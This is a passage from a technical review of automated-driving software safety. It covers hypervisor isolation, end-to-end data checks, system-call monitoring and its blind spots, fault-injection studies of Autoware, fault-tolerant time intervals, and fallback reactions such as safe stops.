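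TÜV Nord most likely examined the design and the demonstrator and concluded that systems built this way could meet ASIL B and SIL 2. That is useful evidence, but it is weaker than a certificate for a finished product. According to Automotive World's *EB corbos Hypervisor receives safety certification*, a different inspection company, TÜV SÜD, certified one part of the product, the base of the hypervisor, to ASIL B as a safety element out of context. This base is the layer beneath the supervisor, so the certificate does not cover the complete system.

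S&P Global (2025) reported that Mobileye would integrate the product into Mobileye Drive, its system designed to drive without human supervision in defined areas. The report still described the product's safety status as a positive technical assessment by TÜV Nord. None of these accounts mentions a certificate for the complete product.

Eclipse S-CORE marks the public version as only QM and describes it as intended for development, so a carmaker cannot use it as evidence for an ASIL B function. Eclipse S-CORE itself isn't ready to install in a car either. *Eclipse S-CORE and AoUs to the Operating System* (Ahmann, 2026) describes S-CORE as a foundation for commercial versions and leaves ISO 26262 compliance to each vehicle project.

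Most of the evidence comes from the developers. The trade reports repeat company announcements, and the Fraunhofer preview describes the product in its developers' terms. TÜV Nord is independent, but the companies report its conclusion without the faults it considered or the tests it ran. An independent fault-injection study would be more informative. It could corrupt the kernel in many ways and count how often the supervisor blocked the damage, missed it or stopped a healthy application.

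### Wrong, old and missing data

Protecting an application's memory does not make the kernel's services correct. Arrighetti and Armbruster do not claim that the kernel works as intended or supplies correct data. They leave each project to handle hardware faults and to decide how to react to a detected violation. The table applies these limits to the position reading.

| Kernel failure | Does memory supervision detect it? | Additional check |
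|---|---|---|
| Writes outside the buffer | Yes | None |
| Changes a digit in the reading | No | Checksum calculated by the receiver |
| Delivers an old reading | No | Time stamp or message counter |
| Returns from `read` too late | No | Deadline measured with an independent clock |
| Never returns, or stops entirely | No | Watchdog outside the kernel |

The checks in the second and third rows are end-to-end. The original sender adds information to the message, and the final recipient uses it to verify the contents, so neither has to trust the software in between. The recipient must run the check in its own protected memory.

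An NMEA position message already has a simple checksum, but it ignores the order of the characters. If the kernel swapped two digits in a latitude, turning 48°12′ into 48°21′, the checksum would still match even though the position had moved by almost 17 kilometres. A standard 32-bit cyclic redundancy check (CRC) would detect this error because it catches any corruption confined to 32 consecutive bits.

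An intruder who controlled the kernel could change the message and recalculate either checksum. A message authentication code prevents this with a secret key shared by the sender and recipient. However, Elektrobit's kernel can read the application's memory, so a key stored there would not stay secret. The application could keep the key in separate security hardware. For incoming data, the sender could instead use a digital signature, which the application can check with a public key.

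An old message can pass all of these tests because its contents were once correct. At 50 km/h, a position that is 200 milliseconds old is almost three metres behind the car. A time stamp reveals the delay only if the application has a reliable clock. If the application gets the time from the same faulty kernel, both the time and the position might be old. A counter reveals repeated or missing messages without a clock, but it does not reveal a delay that is the same for every message.

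The sensor or another trusted component has to add the checksum, because one added by a Linux driver will not catch errors that occurred before the data reached that driver. Outgoing commands need the same protection, because a successful `write` shows only that the kernel accepted the data. The brake controller should verify each command's checksum and counter, and detect when commands stop arriving.

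The kernel could also damage the safety application without attempting a write itself, by giving the wrong address to a device that accesses memory directly. A network adapter, for example, can place incoming data in memory without going through the processor's translation tables. Ahmann lists a hardware unit that restricts such transfers among the features S-CORE expects. S-CORE also requires the operating system to isolate the memory of different processes but makes isolation in time optional.

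A watchdog covers the case in which the application stops running. In Elektrobit's design, the hypervisor checks that the application is executing, and at least one safety application must also send a regular health signal. Elektrobit's demonstration includes a test that stops this signal. The console then reports a missed heartbeat and a transition to the safe state. Nothing further happens because the emulator has no component to carry out the reaction.

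In the demonstration's emulator, the health monitor waits about 50 seconds before becoming active so that a slow start doesn't trigger it. It has only one signal input, so integrators need to have one safety application collect the health signals of the others and report for all of them. If that application sent its signal without checking the others, one of them could stop unnoticed.

An application can keep sending a healthy signal after its driving function has stopped working, for example if a separate thread sends the signal while the main thread waits forever inside `read`. The application should send the signal only after it has completed a cycle with valid, recent data. S-CORE also expects a watchdog outside the main chip, which can still react if the whole processor fails.

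This qualifies Elektrobit's claim that a badly executed Linux update affects only reliability. If an update introduced a driver fault that delivered old positions, the car's safety would depend on the application's own checks. If the update crashed the kernel, safety would depend on whether the car could do without the function.

### Ringmaster and an application that outlives Linux

*Ringmaster* (Habeeb and Chen, 2026) gives the protected program its own small operating system and treats Linux as an outside service. This trusted system has about 28,000 lines of code, compared with nearly 40 million for Linux. It runs in TrustZone, an isolated environment on Arm processors, and controls when the protected program and Linux may run.

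The program sends each system call to one of the two systems. The trusted system handles memory, scheduling, the time, random numbers and critical devices such as serial ports. Linux handles files and network connections, because handling them in the trusted system would require much more trusted code. Many programs can cope with an unreliable network, so relying on Linux for networking is sensible.

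An ordinary `read` would still let Linux delay the program indefinitely. Ringmaster avoids this with `io_uring`, a Linux interface that uses two queues in shared memory. The program puts a request in one queue, continues with other work and checks the other for the result later. Older programs written to wait for each call can set a time limit.

Linux can change shared memory at any moment, even after the program has checked it. Ringmaster's library therefore copies each completion record into private memory before the program uses it, and ignores completions that do not match a request. These measures protect the exchange but do not ensure that the data is correct, so the program still has to authenticate messages or check that their values are plausible.

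Habeeb and Chen define timeliness with a game. A program must send a valid message to a serial device within time T, but Linux holds the message, and checking and sending it takes T/2. If Linux supplies a valid message in the first half of the period, the program must send it. If Linux supplies nothing or an invalid message, the program can send a backup. The guarantee covers the program's ability to respond but not the quality of the backup.

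Ringmaster was tested on a drone with a Raspberry Pi 4 that planned its path and used lidar to avoid obstacles. During the flight, an obstacle appeared on the planned route. When the planner ran as an ordinary Linux process, killing it after the mission started made the drone fail the test. With Ringmaster, the drone still avoided the obstacle when the researchers exhausted Linux's resources or crashed it completely. The trusted system controlled both the lidar and the link to the autopilot, so the drone did not need Linux for this manoeuvre. The experiment did not test how well the planner would handle plausible but wrong sensor data from Linux.

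Ringmaster reduced file and network throughput by at most 3% compared with ordinary programs using `io_uring`. Individual calls slowed down more, with an average `read` taking 3.02 microseconds instead of 1.63 and the slowest taking 585 instead of 84. In these tests, the protected program had a processor core to itself. Habeeb and Chen also exclude delays caused by competition for caches and memory bandwidth, which a real vehicle computer would have to control.

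Ringmaster's main advantage over Elektrobit's design is that its programs can keep running after Linux crashes, using the devices that the trusted system controls. Elektrobit's safety application depends on Linux for processor time, so it stops in a crash and something else has to take over. Ringmaster also prevents Linux from reading a program's private memory, so the program can keep encryption keys there.

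In return, the trusted system needs a driver for every device the safety function depends on. Drivers for serial ports and vehicle networks are fairly small. Cameras and graphics processors need much larger ones, and Javaid cites the availability of graphics drivers as a reason for using Linux. The Ringmaster prototype also lacks some common features, including `fork`, which duplicates a running process, and support for multiple threads in one program. It could suit a small function such as radar-based emergency braking, but a large perception program would be harder to move out of Linux.

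## Which failures show up in system calls and which do not

A call monitor can detect a failure only if the failure changes the call trace, meaning which calls a program makes, their order, their timing, or their arguments and return values. Many serious driving errors change none of these. The table sorts common failures by the trace they leave, assuming that the monitor records each call at entry and exit with its time, file descriptor and return value, but not message contents.

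| Failure | What happens in the trace | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | The process ends and its calls stop | Clear |
| Hang | The next expected call never comes | Clear |
| Missing device | `open` or `read` returns an error | Clear |
| Failed input or output | A call returns an error or transfers too few bytes | Clear |
| Runaway memory use | The process keeps requesting memory and releases little | Clear |
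| Unexpected process or file access | `execve` or `open` appears where the program never normally uses it | Clear |
| Overload | The usual calls come in the usual order, but later | Partial |
| Late messages | The gaps between incoming messages grow | Partial |
| Deadlock | Threads start to wait and never stop, which at first looks like ordinary waiting | Partial |
| Corrupted state | The calls change only if the program takes a different path | Partial |
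| Missed pedestrian | The detector goes through its usual steps and publishes a list without the pedestrian | Usually none |
| Bad calibration | The program reads a wrong value with the usual calls and computes with it | Usually none |
| Unsafe plan | The planner publishes a dangerous trajectory in a normal message | Usually none |
| Wrong number from the same code path | The calculation takes place in the program's own memory | Usually none |

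Even failures that show up clearly in system calls require a suitable monitor. A program that crashes or hangs stops making calls, so the monitor needs a time limit to detect the failure. A missing device produces an error code, which *Guardauto* would not record because it captures calls only at entry. It might still detect the program's reaction, such as repeated attempts to open the device.

Overload is harder to detect because the order of calls stays the same. A program that runs at half speed but repeats its usual pattern keeps almost the same *Multi-IF* score. A timed rule would detect the slowdown once it exceeded a limit.

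When a message is late, the trace shows that a receiving call returned late, but often not which message was late or where the delay arose. Yu, Lee and colleagues (2026) get more information with *ros2probe*, which decodes the headers of ROS 2 messages on the network, which contain sequence numbers. When they deliberately dropped 10% or 20% of packets, the tool identified every message that the receiving program had lost. The standard ROS 2 recorder identified only 9% and 22% of those losses, because it subscribes to the topic and receives its own copy of each message, so it loses different ones.

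Corrupted state can produce almost any system-call trace. A cosmic ray that flips one bit in a memory address may crash the program. The same flip in a loop counter may cause a hang, and in a coordinate it may shift an obstacle's recorded position by several metres without changing any system calls. Crashes may be only a small share of failures. *BRAUM*, a study by Gan, Whatmough and colleagues of how errors spread through Autoware, cites an earlier count of 499 bugs in Autoware and Apollo, 10.6% of which crashed the system.

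The last four verdicts include "usually" because wrong data can affect system calls indirectly. A planner that receives badly calibrated positions may find no route, try again and publish late. Such delays are not a reliable sign, since a slightly wrong calibration may cause none. A missed pedestrian may not involve a malfunction in the ordinary sense, and a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards. An intruder may also imitate a program's normal behaviour, so a normal trace does not rule out an attack.

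### Three failures and one monitor

Suppose a perception process sends a list of objects to a planner, which publishes a new trajectory ten times a second. A monitor watches both processes and raises an alarm if the planner goes 150 milliseconds without publishing, if either process produces too many unfamiliar call sequences, or if either has grown by more than 100 MB since start-up.

First, the planner stalls when it receives an object list and enters an infinite loop. It would normally publish about 60 milliseconds later, but it makes no further calls, and the time limit expires 150 milliseconds after the last trajectory. A car at 50 km/h travels about two metres in those 150 milliseconds. The sequence check does not detect the stall, because every call before the loop was normal. The *Multi-IF* score would be undefined for a one-second window with no calls, because it divides by the number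 of calls.

Now suppose the planner works but leaks 1 KB of memory in every cycle, or 10 KB a second. Programs usually get memory through a library that requests larger blocks from the kernel and divides them up. If each block is 130 KB, then every 13 seconds the leak causes one extra call to `brk`, which enlarges the process's memory. Most one-second windows contain no sign of the leak. The extra call may register as unfamiliar in the sequence check, but it will probably fall below a threshold that allows for small deviations.

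The memory check detects this leak slowly but in time. The planner's memory use grows by 36 MB an hour and reaches the 100 MB limit in just under three hours. If the computer had 2 GB to spare, the leak would take more than two days to exhaust it. A planner that legitimately stores more map data during a long journey could trigger the same alarm, so engineers need to know how much memory it should use.

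Finally, the perception process labels a pedestrian as a signpost. It makes the usual system calls to receive the camera frame, run its neural network and publish the object list. The list has the right number of objects, so the message may be the same length as a correct one. The planner receives it on time, plans a path on the assumption that the signpost will not move, and publishes the path 60 milliseconds later. None of the three checks raises an alarm. Stricter thresholds would not help, because a correct run could produce exactly the same trace.

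If the network had missed the pedestrian completely, the message would be slightly shorter. A shorter message is no use as a warning, because the number of objects around a car changes all the time.

### Activity that bypasses the kernel

Some of the software's normal activity never appears in a system-call trace, so a monitor cannot learn to recognize it.

Shared memory is the most obvious example, because processes need system calls only to set it up. The receiver may still make a `futex` call to sleep until data arrives, which shows that it waited but not what it received. If the receiver polls the region instead, the trace does not show the wait either. The tool built by Yu and colleagues has a similar gap, because it captures only messages that appear on the network. Developers can cover this gap with counters in the messages or tracepoints in the middleware.

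A thread can usually take a free lock without entering the kernel, and makes a `futex` call only if it has to wait. If threads deadlock while sleeping, their `futex` calls never return. Deadlocked threads that instead keep testing the lock in a loop make no system calls and use a lot of processor time.

Much of the computation in perception runs on accelerators, such as graphics processors (GPUs). The program gives the GPU its input and instructions through a driver, sometimes with `ioctl` calls and sometimes by writing to a command queue in memory. The GPU then runs the neural network without making system calls. If the GPU never finishes, a trace may show the program waiting too long for the result, but it cannot show that a result is wrong.

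Cheng and colleagues gave their object-detection function exclusive use of the GPU. Their experiments covered localization and mapping, so their 100% detection rates against a malicious program are not evidence about object detection. They plan to trace computation more closely by intercepting other programming interfaces.

Clock reads can also bypass the kernel. On Linux, a program usually gets the time through the vDSO, a small library that the kernel places in every process's memory. The library calculates the time from a processor counter and values that the kernel updates in a shared page. If those values were wrong, the program could put the wrong time on its messages without making a system call. Some virtual machines do not support this shortcut, so the same function makes a system call on them. A sequence model trained on such a machine may therefore raise false alarms on one where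 the shortcut works.

### Execution anomalies in robot software

*Detecting Execution Anomalies As an Oracle for Autonomy Software Robustness* (Katz, Hutchison and colleagues, ICRA 2020) tested whether low-level signals can reveal unsafe behaviour in robots. The study did not record system calls, but its signals have the same main weakness as a plain call trace, because they describe how a program runs and not the values it computes.

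The researchers recorded three sets of signals:

- processor time in user and kernel mode, and the amount of physical and virtual memory, sampled at a fixed frequency
- memory accesses and memory errors, using the debugging tool Memcheck
- counts of instructions and memory writes, with the highest and lowest addresses used, from a tool of their own called SignalSeer

The researchers ran two robots in simulation. For BenchMark Bot, a research system, they tested only the path-planning node. For Fetch, a commercial warehouse robot, they used a demonstration in which the arm moves around obstacles. They first recorded normal runs and grouped similar ones into clusters. They then replaced values in the robots' input messages with exceptional ones, such as -1, the largest possible integer or "not a number", and recorded more runs.

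The researchers scored each new run by dividing its distance from a cluster's centre by the average distance of that cluster's own members from the centre. They used the cluster that gave the lowest score and flagged the run if that score was above 1. This threshold is strict, since some normal runs will usually lie further out than the average.

A run counted as unsafe if it broke a rule based on the robots' documentation, such as a limit on the speed or position of Fetch's torso lift. The table shows the share of rule-breaking runs that each method found and, in brackets, the share of its alarms that did not correspond to a broken rule.

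| Signals | BenchMark Bot | Fetch |
|---|---|---|
| Processor time and memory size | 44% (0%) | 11% (50%) |
| Memory accesses | 66% (45%) | 35% (25%) |
| Instruction and write counts | 100% (0%) | 50% (25%) |
| Crashes only | 44% (0%) | 6% (0%) |

Katz and colleagues do not report how many faults these shares are based on, so the precision of the shares is unclear, but the pattern is still informative. Monitoring processor time and memory size, which a vehicle could collect with little computation, detected no larger a share of the violations on BenchMark Bot than a simple check for crashes. Tools that add monitoring code to the program's instructions did better. The researchers recommend their method mainly for testing, partly because the overhead of this added code can disturb a robot's timing.

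No method found more than half of the violations on Fetch. The researchers think one reason is that some violations, such as exceeding a speed limit, appear only in the data. A call monitor would have the same difficulty detecting an arm that moves too fast in response to a normal-looking message.

Some apparent false alarms were real faults. Memcheck flagged several BenchMark Bot runs that had broken no rule. The researchers examined the inputs and found altered map messages that could corrupt the program's memory without crashing it. Low-level signals can therefore reveal damage before it affects the robot's behaviour, and a test that counts only visible failures will underrate these signals.

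### Errors that Autoware masks or passes on

An undetected error is not always dangerous. If perception misses a pedestrian but the planned route stays well clear of them, the car still drives safely. Gan and colleagues measured how often Autoware masks errors in this way by connecting it to the driving simulator CARLA and injecting 14,196 errors into 23 nodes over 30 days.

Some injections flipped a random bit in a processor register. Others imitated attacks on perception by changing an object's label or removing its bounding box, or moved the car's estimated position by 5 to 300 metres. Still others imitated software bugs by adding random errors to a node's output. The researchers compared the results with 5,000 fault-free runs and checked whether each error reached the actuator commands.

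| Node | Function | Errors that reached the actuators |
|---|---|---|
| `decision_maker` | Manages the driving state | 100% |
| `twist_gate` | Passes on the final speed and steering command | 80.6% |
| `twist_filter` | Smooths the commands | 69.2% |
| `velocity_set` | Adjusts speed for obstacles and stop lines | 36.3% |
| `ndt_matching` | Locates the car by matching lidar data to a map | 23.4% |
| Seven perception nodes | Detect, track and predict objects | 0% |

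Errors near the end of the chain mostly got through because little software remained to correct them. Several mechanisms limited earlier errors. The smoothing filter reduced sudden jumps, and some nodes ignored a faulty input because the current driving state did not require it. In perception, Autoware discarded camera boxes that matched no lidar detection. It then combined the remaining boxes with the raw lidar points, so an object missing from the list of detected objects could still appear on the planner's map of obstacles.

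The 0% for perception should be read with some caution. Adding raw lidar points can restore a missing object but cannot remove a false one. The study's table also gives 0% for the node that searches for a path around obstacles, although a later passage reports that some of that node's errors got through. If the simulated car seldom needed to steer around anything, the scenarios may explain the result as much as sensor fusion does. The researchers also counted an output as corrupted only if it fell far outside the fault-free range, so smaller errors may have been counted as masked. But a corrupted command need not cause an accident, because the car may correct its course in the next cycle.

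The study did not record system calls, but many of its injected errors changed only the numbers in a message, so they probably would not have changed the node's calls. This seriously limits a call monitor on `twist_gate`, where most wrong numbers reach the actuators. On a perception process, a monitor could instead raise an alarm about a fault that the rest of the software would mask.

Gan and colleagues also tested a check on the values themselves. It compares a node's inputs and outputs with their recent averages, replaces suspicious inputs, and runs the node again if the output is suspicious. This reduced the share of `twist_gate` errors that reached the actuators from 80.6% to 8.3%. In 97.3% of the remaining failures, the check had treated a real, sudden change as an error and replaced it with an earlier average, which would be dangerous during emergency braking.

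### Monitors of driving behaviour

Monitors that read the objects, plans and commands inside the driving software can detect errors that leave a normal system-call trace. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) checks Apollo's planned trajectories against Chinese traffic laws written in formal logic, and alters a trajectory that is likely to break one. In one example, the plan puts the car 0.75 metres past the stop line, moving at 3.89 metres per second, when the light is red. The data includes the positions, speeds and predicted light colours, so a rule can detect the problem several seconds in advance. But the check assumes accurate sensor data, so it would accept a plan that appears lawful only because perception missed a pedestrian.

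In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) train a neural network, rather than write rules, to predict collisions. Their FusionMonitor reads the outputs of Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules over the last ten frames and estimates whether the car will collide within three seconds. They tested it in CARLA on a highway where other vehicles cut in and at a junction without protected turns. The test data contained 25 collisions in 100 highway runs and 92 in 177 junction runs.

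The researchers set the alarm threshold so that the monitor would wrongly flag about 5% or 1% of safe frames. They then searched for simulated situations in which the monitor performed poorly and retrained it on those situations.

| Scenario and target rate of false alarms | Unsafe frames detected | Share of flagged frames that were unsafe | Unsafe frames detected after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
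| Highway, 5% | 47.0% | 20.4% | 53.9% |
| Highway, 1% | 17.6% | 30.9% | 22.0% |
| Junction, 5% | 76.3% | 56.3% | 77.6% |
| Junction, 1% | 54.3% | 79.4% | 55.8% |

At the 5% setting, the original monitor's warnings came an average of 2.31 seconds before the collisions it detected on the highway and 2.48 seconds before those it detected at the junction. These averages count only collisions preceded by at least three consecutive warnings. Each prediction took 6.26 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, well within Apollo's control cycle of 50 to 100 milliseconds. A three-second horizon does not guarantee enough time to intervene.

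The older methods in the comparison did worse. At the 1% setting, a simple time-to-collision check detected none of the unsafe highway frames and 1.6% of those at the junction. False alarms are still a problem. The test data has about 59 unsafe frames per collision, covering up to three seconds, which implies roughly 20 frames a second. At that rate, wrongly flagging 1% of safe frames would produce about 700 flagged frames in an hour of similar driving, although neighbouring frames may belong to the same warning.

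If Apollo fails to detect a pedestrian, that pedestrian is also missing from FusionMonitor's input. The monitor might still learn indirect signs of these errors, such as an object that keeps appearing and disappearing, because its training labels come from the simulator's record of actual collisions. The two test scenarios involved other vehicles and no pedestrians, so they do not show whether this works.

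*Connected Dependability Cage* detects perception errors more directly by comparing independent detectors. Its function monitor calculates a safety zone around the car from its speed, steering angle and braking distance, and checks whether the detectors agree about the objects inside it. *Connected Dependability Cage* tested this in a car park, using a Volkswagen ID.3 and a box with a picture of a car attached. The camera model classified the picture as a truck, while the lidar model found no vehicle. When the box entered the safety zone, the disagreement triggered an emergency stop.

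The test used only two detectors, so the disagreement showed that at least one was wrong but not which one. If both had missed a pedestrian, they would have agreed, and the function monitor would have raised no alarm.

A second monitor checks for scenes unlike the training data. In its test, a person lay in the car's path. The training data had no people in that posture, and the monitor triggered an emergency stop. After the researchers retrained the perception model on the recording, it recognized the person as a pedestrian and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. The planner then had to avoid the person on its own, but the test did not examine whether it would. Both tests were demonstrations and gave no detection rate or false alarm rate. The researchers did not test the planned switch to a simpler perception system.

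Monitors of this kind might catch the pedestrian mislabelled as a signpost if a second detector disagreed about the label. They would be much less useful for detecting the planner's memory leak, because its objects, plans and commands could remain correct until the computer ran short of memory, many hours after the system-call monitor would have raised an alarm.

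## From alarm to safe vehicle

An alarm protects people only if another part of the vehicle completes its response before the fault becomes dangerous. ISO 26262 calls the time available the fault-tolerant time interval.

### The fault-tolerant time interval

The standard's definition, which Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, restate, is the minimum time from the occurrence of a fault to a possible hazardous event. It assumes that no safety mechanism intervenes. A monitor and the reaction it triggers are fast enough only if

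detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

Detection time runs from the fault to the alarm, and reaction time runs from the alarm to a safe state. Their sum is the fault handling time interval, the standard's term as given in *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024).

Detection time starts when the fault occurs, even if the system-call trace still looks normal. If a flipped bit doesn't change the planner's calls until two seconds later, those two seconds count, however quickly the monitor then responds.

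The end of the interval is harder to determine. Jones and colleagues report that engineers can record exactly when a fault occurred but still judge subjectively when the hazard begins. They propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, calculated from distance, relative speed, acceleration and the surroundings. Engineers inject a fault and measure how long the score takes to cross a threshold. The shortest time for each hazard becomes its interval. Someone still has to choose the threshold, so the method retains some subjective judgement.

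### One second at 30 metres per second

*Multi-IF* judges system calls in one-second windows. At 108 km/h, a vehicle travels 30 metres while such a monitor collects the calls, before analysis or braking begins. That speed is within the range of automated lane-keeping systems, for which regulators adopted a proposal to raise the maximum to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022).

The delay can be longer if a fault occurs late in a window, because that window may contain too few unusual calls to trigger an alarm. The alarm may then not come until the end of the next window, almost two seconds and 60 metres after the fault. If the monitor waits for a second suspicious window, the vehicle travels another 30 metres. If the vehicle then brakes at 5 m/s², it needs six more seconds and 90 metres to stop. The monitor could shorten the wait by re-examining the latest second of calls every 100 milliseconds,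 but making ten decisions a second would give it more chances to raise a false alarm.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which covers fully automated vehicles, divides driving into operational functions, which work in milliseconds, and tactical functions, which work in seconds. Steering within a lane is operational, while choosing a lane is tactical. If a wrong steering command gives a car a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s² and the car has 0.8 metres of free space on each side, it leaves its lane after about 0.9 seconds. A one-second monitoring window may not have closed by then.

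The times in the table below are illustrative, because each depends on the vehicle and the traffic.

| Fault | Time before danger | Suitable mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| The planner leaks 10 KB of memory a second, with 2 GB to spare | Days | Periodic memory check |
| An intruder collects data but has not yet touched the controls | Perhaps minutes | One-second call window |
| The planner hangs, and the car can safely follow its last trajectory for three seconds | Three seconds | Time limit of 150 ms between trajectories |
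| Lidar data stops reaching the emergency brake function | A fraction of a second if an obstacle is close | Timer in the brake function |
| The steering command jumps to a wrong value | Under a second | Check in the steering controller |

*Maxwait* (2026) describes a timer of the kind in the fourth row. In its emergency braking example, the timer triggers the function at set times whether or not the lidar and radar data have arrived. The function can therefore detect a missing input within a known time, even if the whole network has failed, as long as its own computer still works. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) sets a stricter requirement for deadlines, that the system should recognize a possible miss while the work is still running, early enough to move to a safe state. A call monitor could help with this if a program made recognizable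 calls partway through its work, but it can't track progress through a long computation that makes no calls.

### Possible reactions and false alarms

At *Multi-IF*'s best localization rate, a vehicle would have about 15 false alarms an hour, so the downside of an unnecessary reaction matters as much as the benefit of a necessary one.

| Reaction | After a real alarm | After a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
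| Log the event | Engineers get evidence, but the vehicle gets no protection | Someone examines a healthy trace |
| Block the call | The vehicle may avoid the harm entirely | A healthy program receives an error and may fail |
| Restart the process | Crashes, hangs and leaked memory may clear | A working function stops and loses its state |
| Switch to a redundant channel | The function continues | The vehicle gives up a working channel and may have no further backup |
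| Limit speed | Braking distance shrinks | The trip takes longer, and faster traffic has to adjust |
| Stop safely | The vehicle no longer depends on the faulty function for driving | The vehicle may obstruct traffic or strand passengers |

Logging is the only reaction in the table that a monitor with 15 false alarms an hour could trigger at every alarm. It can still improve safety later, because engineers can use the recordings for retraining. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, the system records the sensor data and the disagreeing outputs whenever one of its monitors raises a flag. Regulators also want such data, and the UN regulation for driverless systems adopted in June 2026 requires manufacturers to monitor and report performance continuously, according to UN News (2026).

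Blocking a system call requires a decision before the kernel carries it out. A seccomp list can do this, but a classifier that waits for a full window of calls has already let them through. A false block can also do more damage than allowing the call. For example, if the kernel refuses the call that resets a receiver's serial port, a brief disconnection becomes a lasting loss of position data.

The 2025 monitoring module restarts failed processes, but a restart helps only if the cause of the failure goes away. A planner that hangs on a particular object list may hang again on the next, almost identical list. Restarting also erases the program's data about its surroundings, so an object tracker, for example, needs several frames to estimate speeds again.

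Redundancy has a similar weakness, since a second copy of the same planner would hang on the same list. Conejo, Puig and colleagues (2024), in *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles*, warn that even separately written versions often contain similar errors. *Connected Dependability Cage* therefore proposes a fallback that works differently. The fallback first excludes a perception model that disagrees with the others. If the scene is unlike the training data, it switches to a simple geometric method that groups lidar points and treats rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians. Beyond that, it can stop the vehicle or call a remote operator.

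The logic that decides when to switch channels could replace a good channel with a bad one if it chooses wrongly. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) requires this logic to meet ASIL D and to complete the switch within the fault-tolerant time interval. A classifier with a substantial false alarm rate could be one input to the logic but would be a poor choice as the only one.

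Limiting speed is a useful compromise when an alarm is uncertain, and the European Commission's regulation lists it among the permitted strategies. Halving the speed from 30 to 15 metres per second reduces the braking distance from 90 to 22.5 metres at a deceleration of 5 m/s². It also gives the monitor time to collect more evidence before the vehicle takes more drastic action.

### Stopping with and without a driver

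*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann et al., 2021) defines three ways a system can respond to a fault. A fail-safe system stops its function and moves to a defined condition that poses no unreasonable risk. A fail-degraded system continues with reduced performance, and a fail-operational system with full performance. Each label applies to particular faults, so the same system may be fail-operational for a broken sensor and fail-safe for a crashed planner.

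Whether something counts as fail-safe also depends on where engineers draw the system's boundary. In one example, two motors steer a car without a mechanical link to the steering wheel. If one motor fails, it releases the steering so that it cannot work against the other, which makes the motor fail-safe. The steering as a whole is safe only if the second motor is strong enough to steer the car alone.

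For lane-centring and similar assistance, the driver is the backup. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the United Nations body that sets vehicle rules, requires the driver to supervise and remain responsible throughout. The car can therefore warn the driver and withdraw the assistance after an alarm. A false alarm is then mostly a nuisance, although a sudden loss of steering support in a bend could still surprise the driver. The regulation also warns that drivers supervise less as a system gets better.

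Under UN Regulation 157, in the copy published by MarkLines, an automated lane-keeping system performs the driving task instead of the driver and must manage all situations, including failures. It can prompt the driver to take over, but it must be able to stop the car if the driver doesn't respond. A driverless vehicle has no driver to take over, so if its computer shut down at 30 metres per second, the vehicle would keep moving with no one steering.

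Such a vehicle instead performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends in a stable, stopped state called a minimal risk condition. Stolte and colleagues point out that this condition is not necessarily safe, because the remaining risk may still be too high. A car stopped on a hard shoulder and one stopped in the middle lane of a motorway could both satisfy the definition.

On 31 March 2026, many of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan. A traffic officer put the number at 100 or more, and police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The cars did not pull over, and some stood in the middle lanes of ring roads (The Next Web, *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan*, 2026). The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, in *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stop to a lost connection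 with Baidu's cloud, which triggered the cars' minimal-risk strategy. It also reports several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours.

No call monitor was reportedly involved, but one could cause the same kind of event. If a carmaker sent a fleet new driving software with an outdated model of normal calls, many vehicles might raise the same false alarm within minutes. Stopping them all would create a traffic hazard. A draft Chinese standard described in the same article would require vehicles to use their own systems to handle a lost connection.

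To stop more safely, the vehicle must keep some ability to drive after the fault. Stolte and colleagues describe Safe Halt, a separate emergency system from a German research project. The normal software continually sends Safe Halt an emergency path with a maximum speed for each section. If that software fails, Safe Halt follows the latest path and adjusts the speed to avoid obstacles detected by an independent perception system. The component that selects between normal and emergency trajectories must be fail-operational. A remaining weakness is that the failing software also planned the emergency path, so the vehicle needs an alarm before that path becomes unreliable.

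The right reaction also depends on the surroundings. Conejo and colleagues built a supervisor for an automated Renault Mégane. Its hazard table assigns a different safe state to the same control failure in each of three driving scenarios. The most critical scenario is a one-lane road with heavy traffic, bad weather and pedestrians trying to cross. The possible safe states include stopping immediately and continuing to drive with slight adjustments. An alarm that reports only "abnormal calls in localization" is not enough to choose between them, so the supervisor also needs data on where the vehicle is and which functions still work.

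### Guardauto

*Guardauto*, a system by Cheng and colleagues, combines call monitoring with recovery and covers every step from the alarm to the repaired software. It divides Autoware into nine partitions, one for each of the eight components and one for the ROS core, which helps the components locate one another. The four components that use devices or load maps run in virtual machines. The rest run in containers, which start faster but share a kernel. Together, the partitions are allocated 12 processor cores and 18 GB of memory, which is every logical core of the test workstation and more than half of its 32 GB.

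Each component has its own monitor, which combines several kinds of evidence:

- A small agent inside the partition reports processor and memory use. These reports also serve as a heartbeat, so their absence indicates a crash.
- A list of permitted programs exposes unexpected processes.
- A list of permitted calls and a one-class classifier check the system calls.
- For path following, the monitor counts control frames, the short messages on the vehicle's internal network. A frame with a low identification number has priority over the others, so a flood of such frames could block the brake or steering commands.

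Only the agent runs inside the partition, so an intruder who controlled the partition could make it report normal memory use.

After an alarm, a planner reads a configuration file and prepares the recovery. If the component has a backup, *Guardauto* starts the backup partition, launches the driving programs in it and then shuts down the original. Otherwise it resets the partition. Starting the backup first makes sense because a healthy component keeps working during most of the recovery if the alarm was false. However, the prototype allows only one backup or reset per component. At 15 false alarms an hour, localization would use its one recovery in about four minutes on average.

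A failure can also spread to other components. If sensor fusion crashes, object tracking stops receiving data and looks faulty too. *Guardauto*'s monitors therefore exchange messages along the path of the data. When a monitor detects a failure, it first checks whether any component that supplies data to its own has also failed. If one has, the monitor waits for that component to be repaired before acting. This avoids restarting healthy software, but a false alarm in localization could delay the repair of a real crash in fusion.

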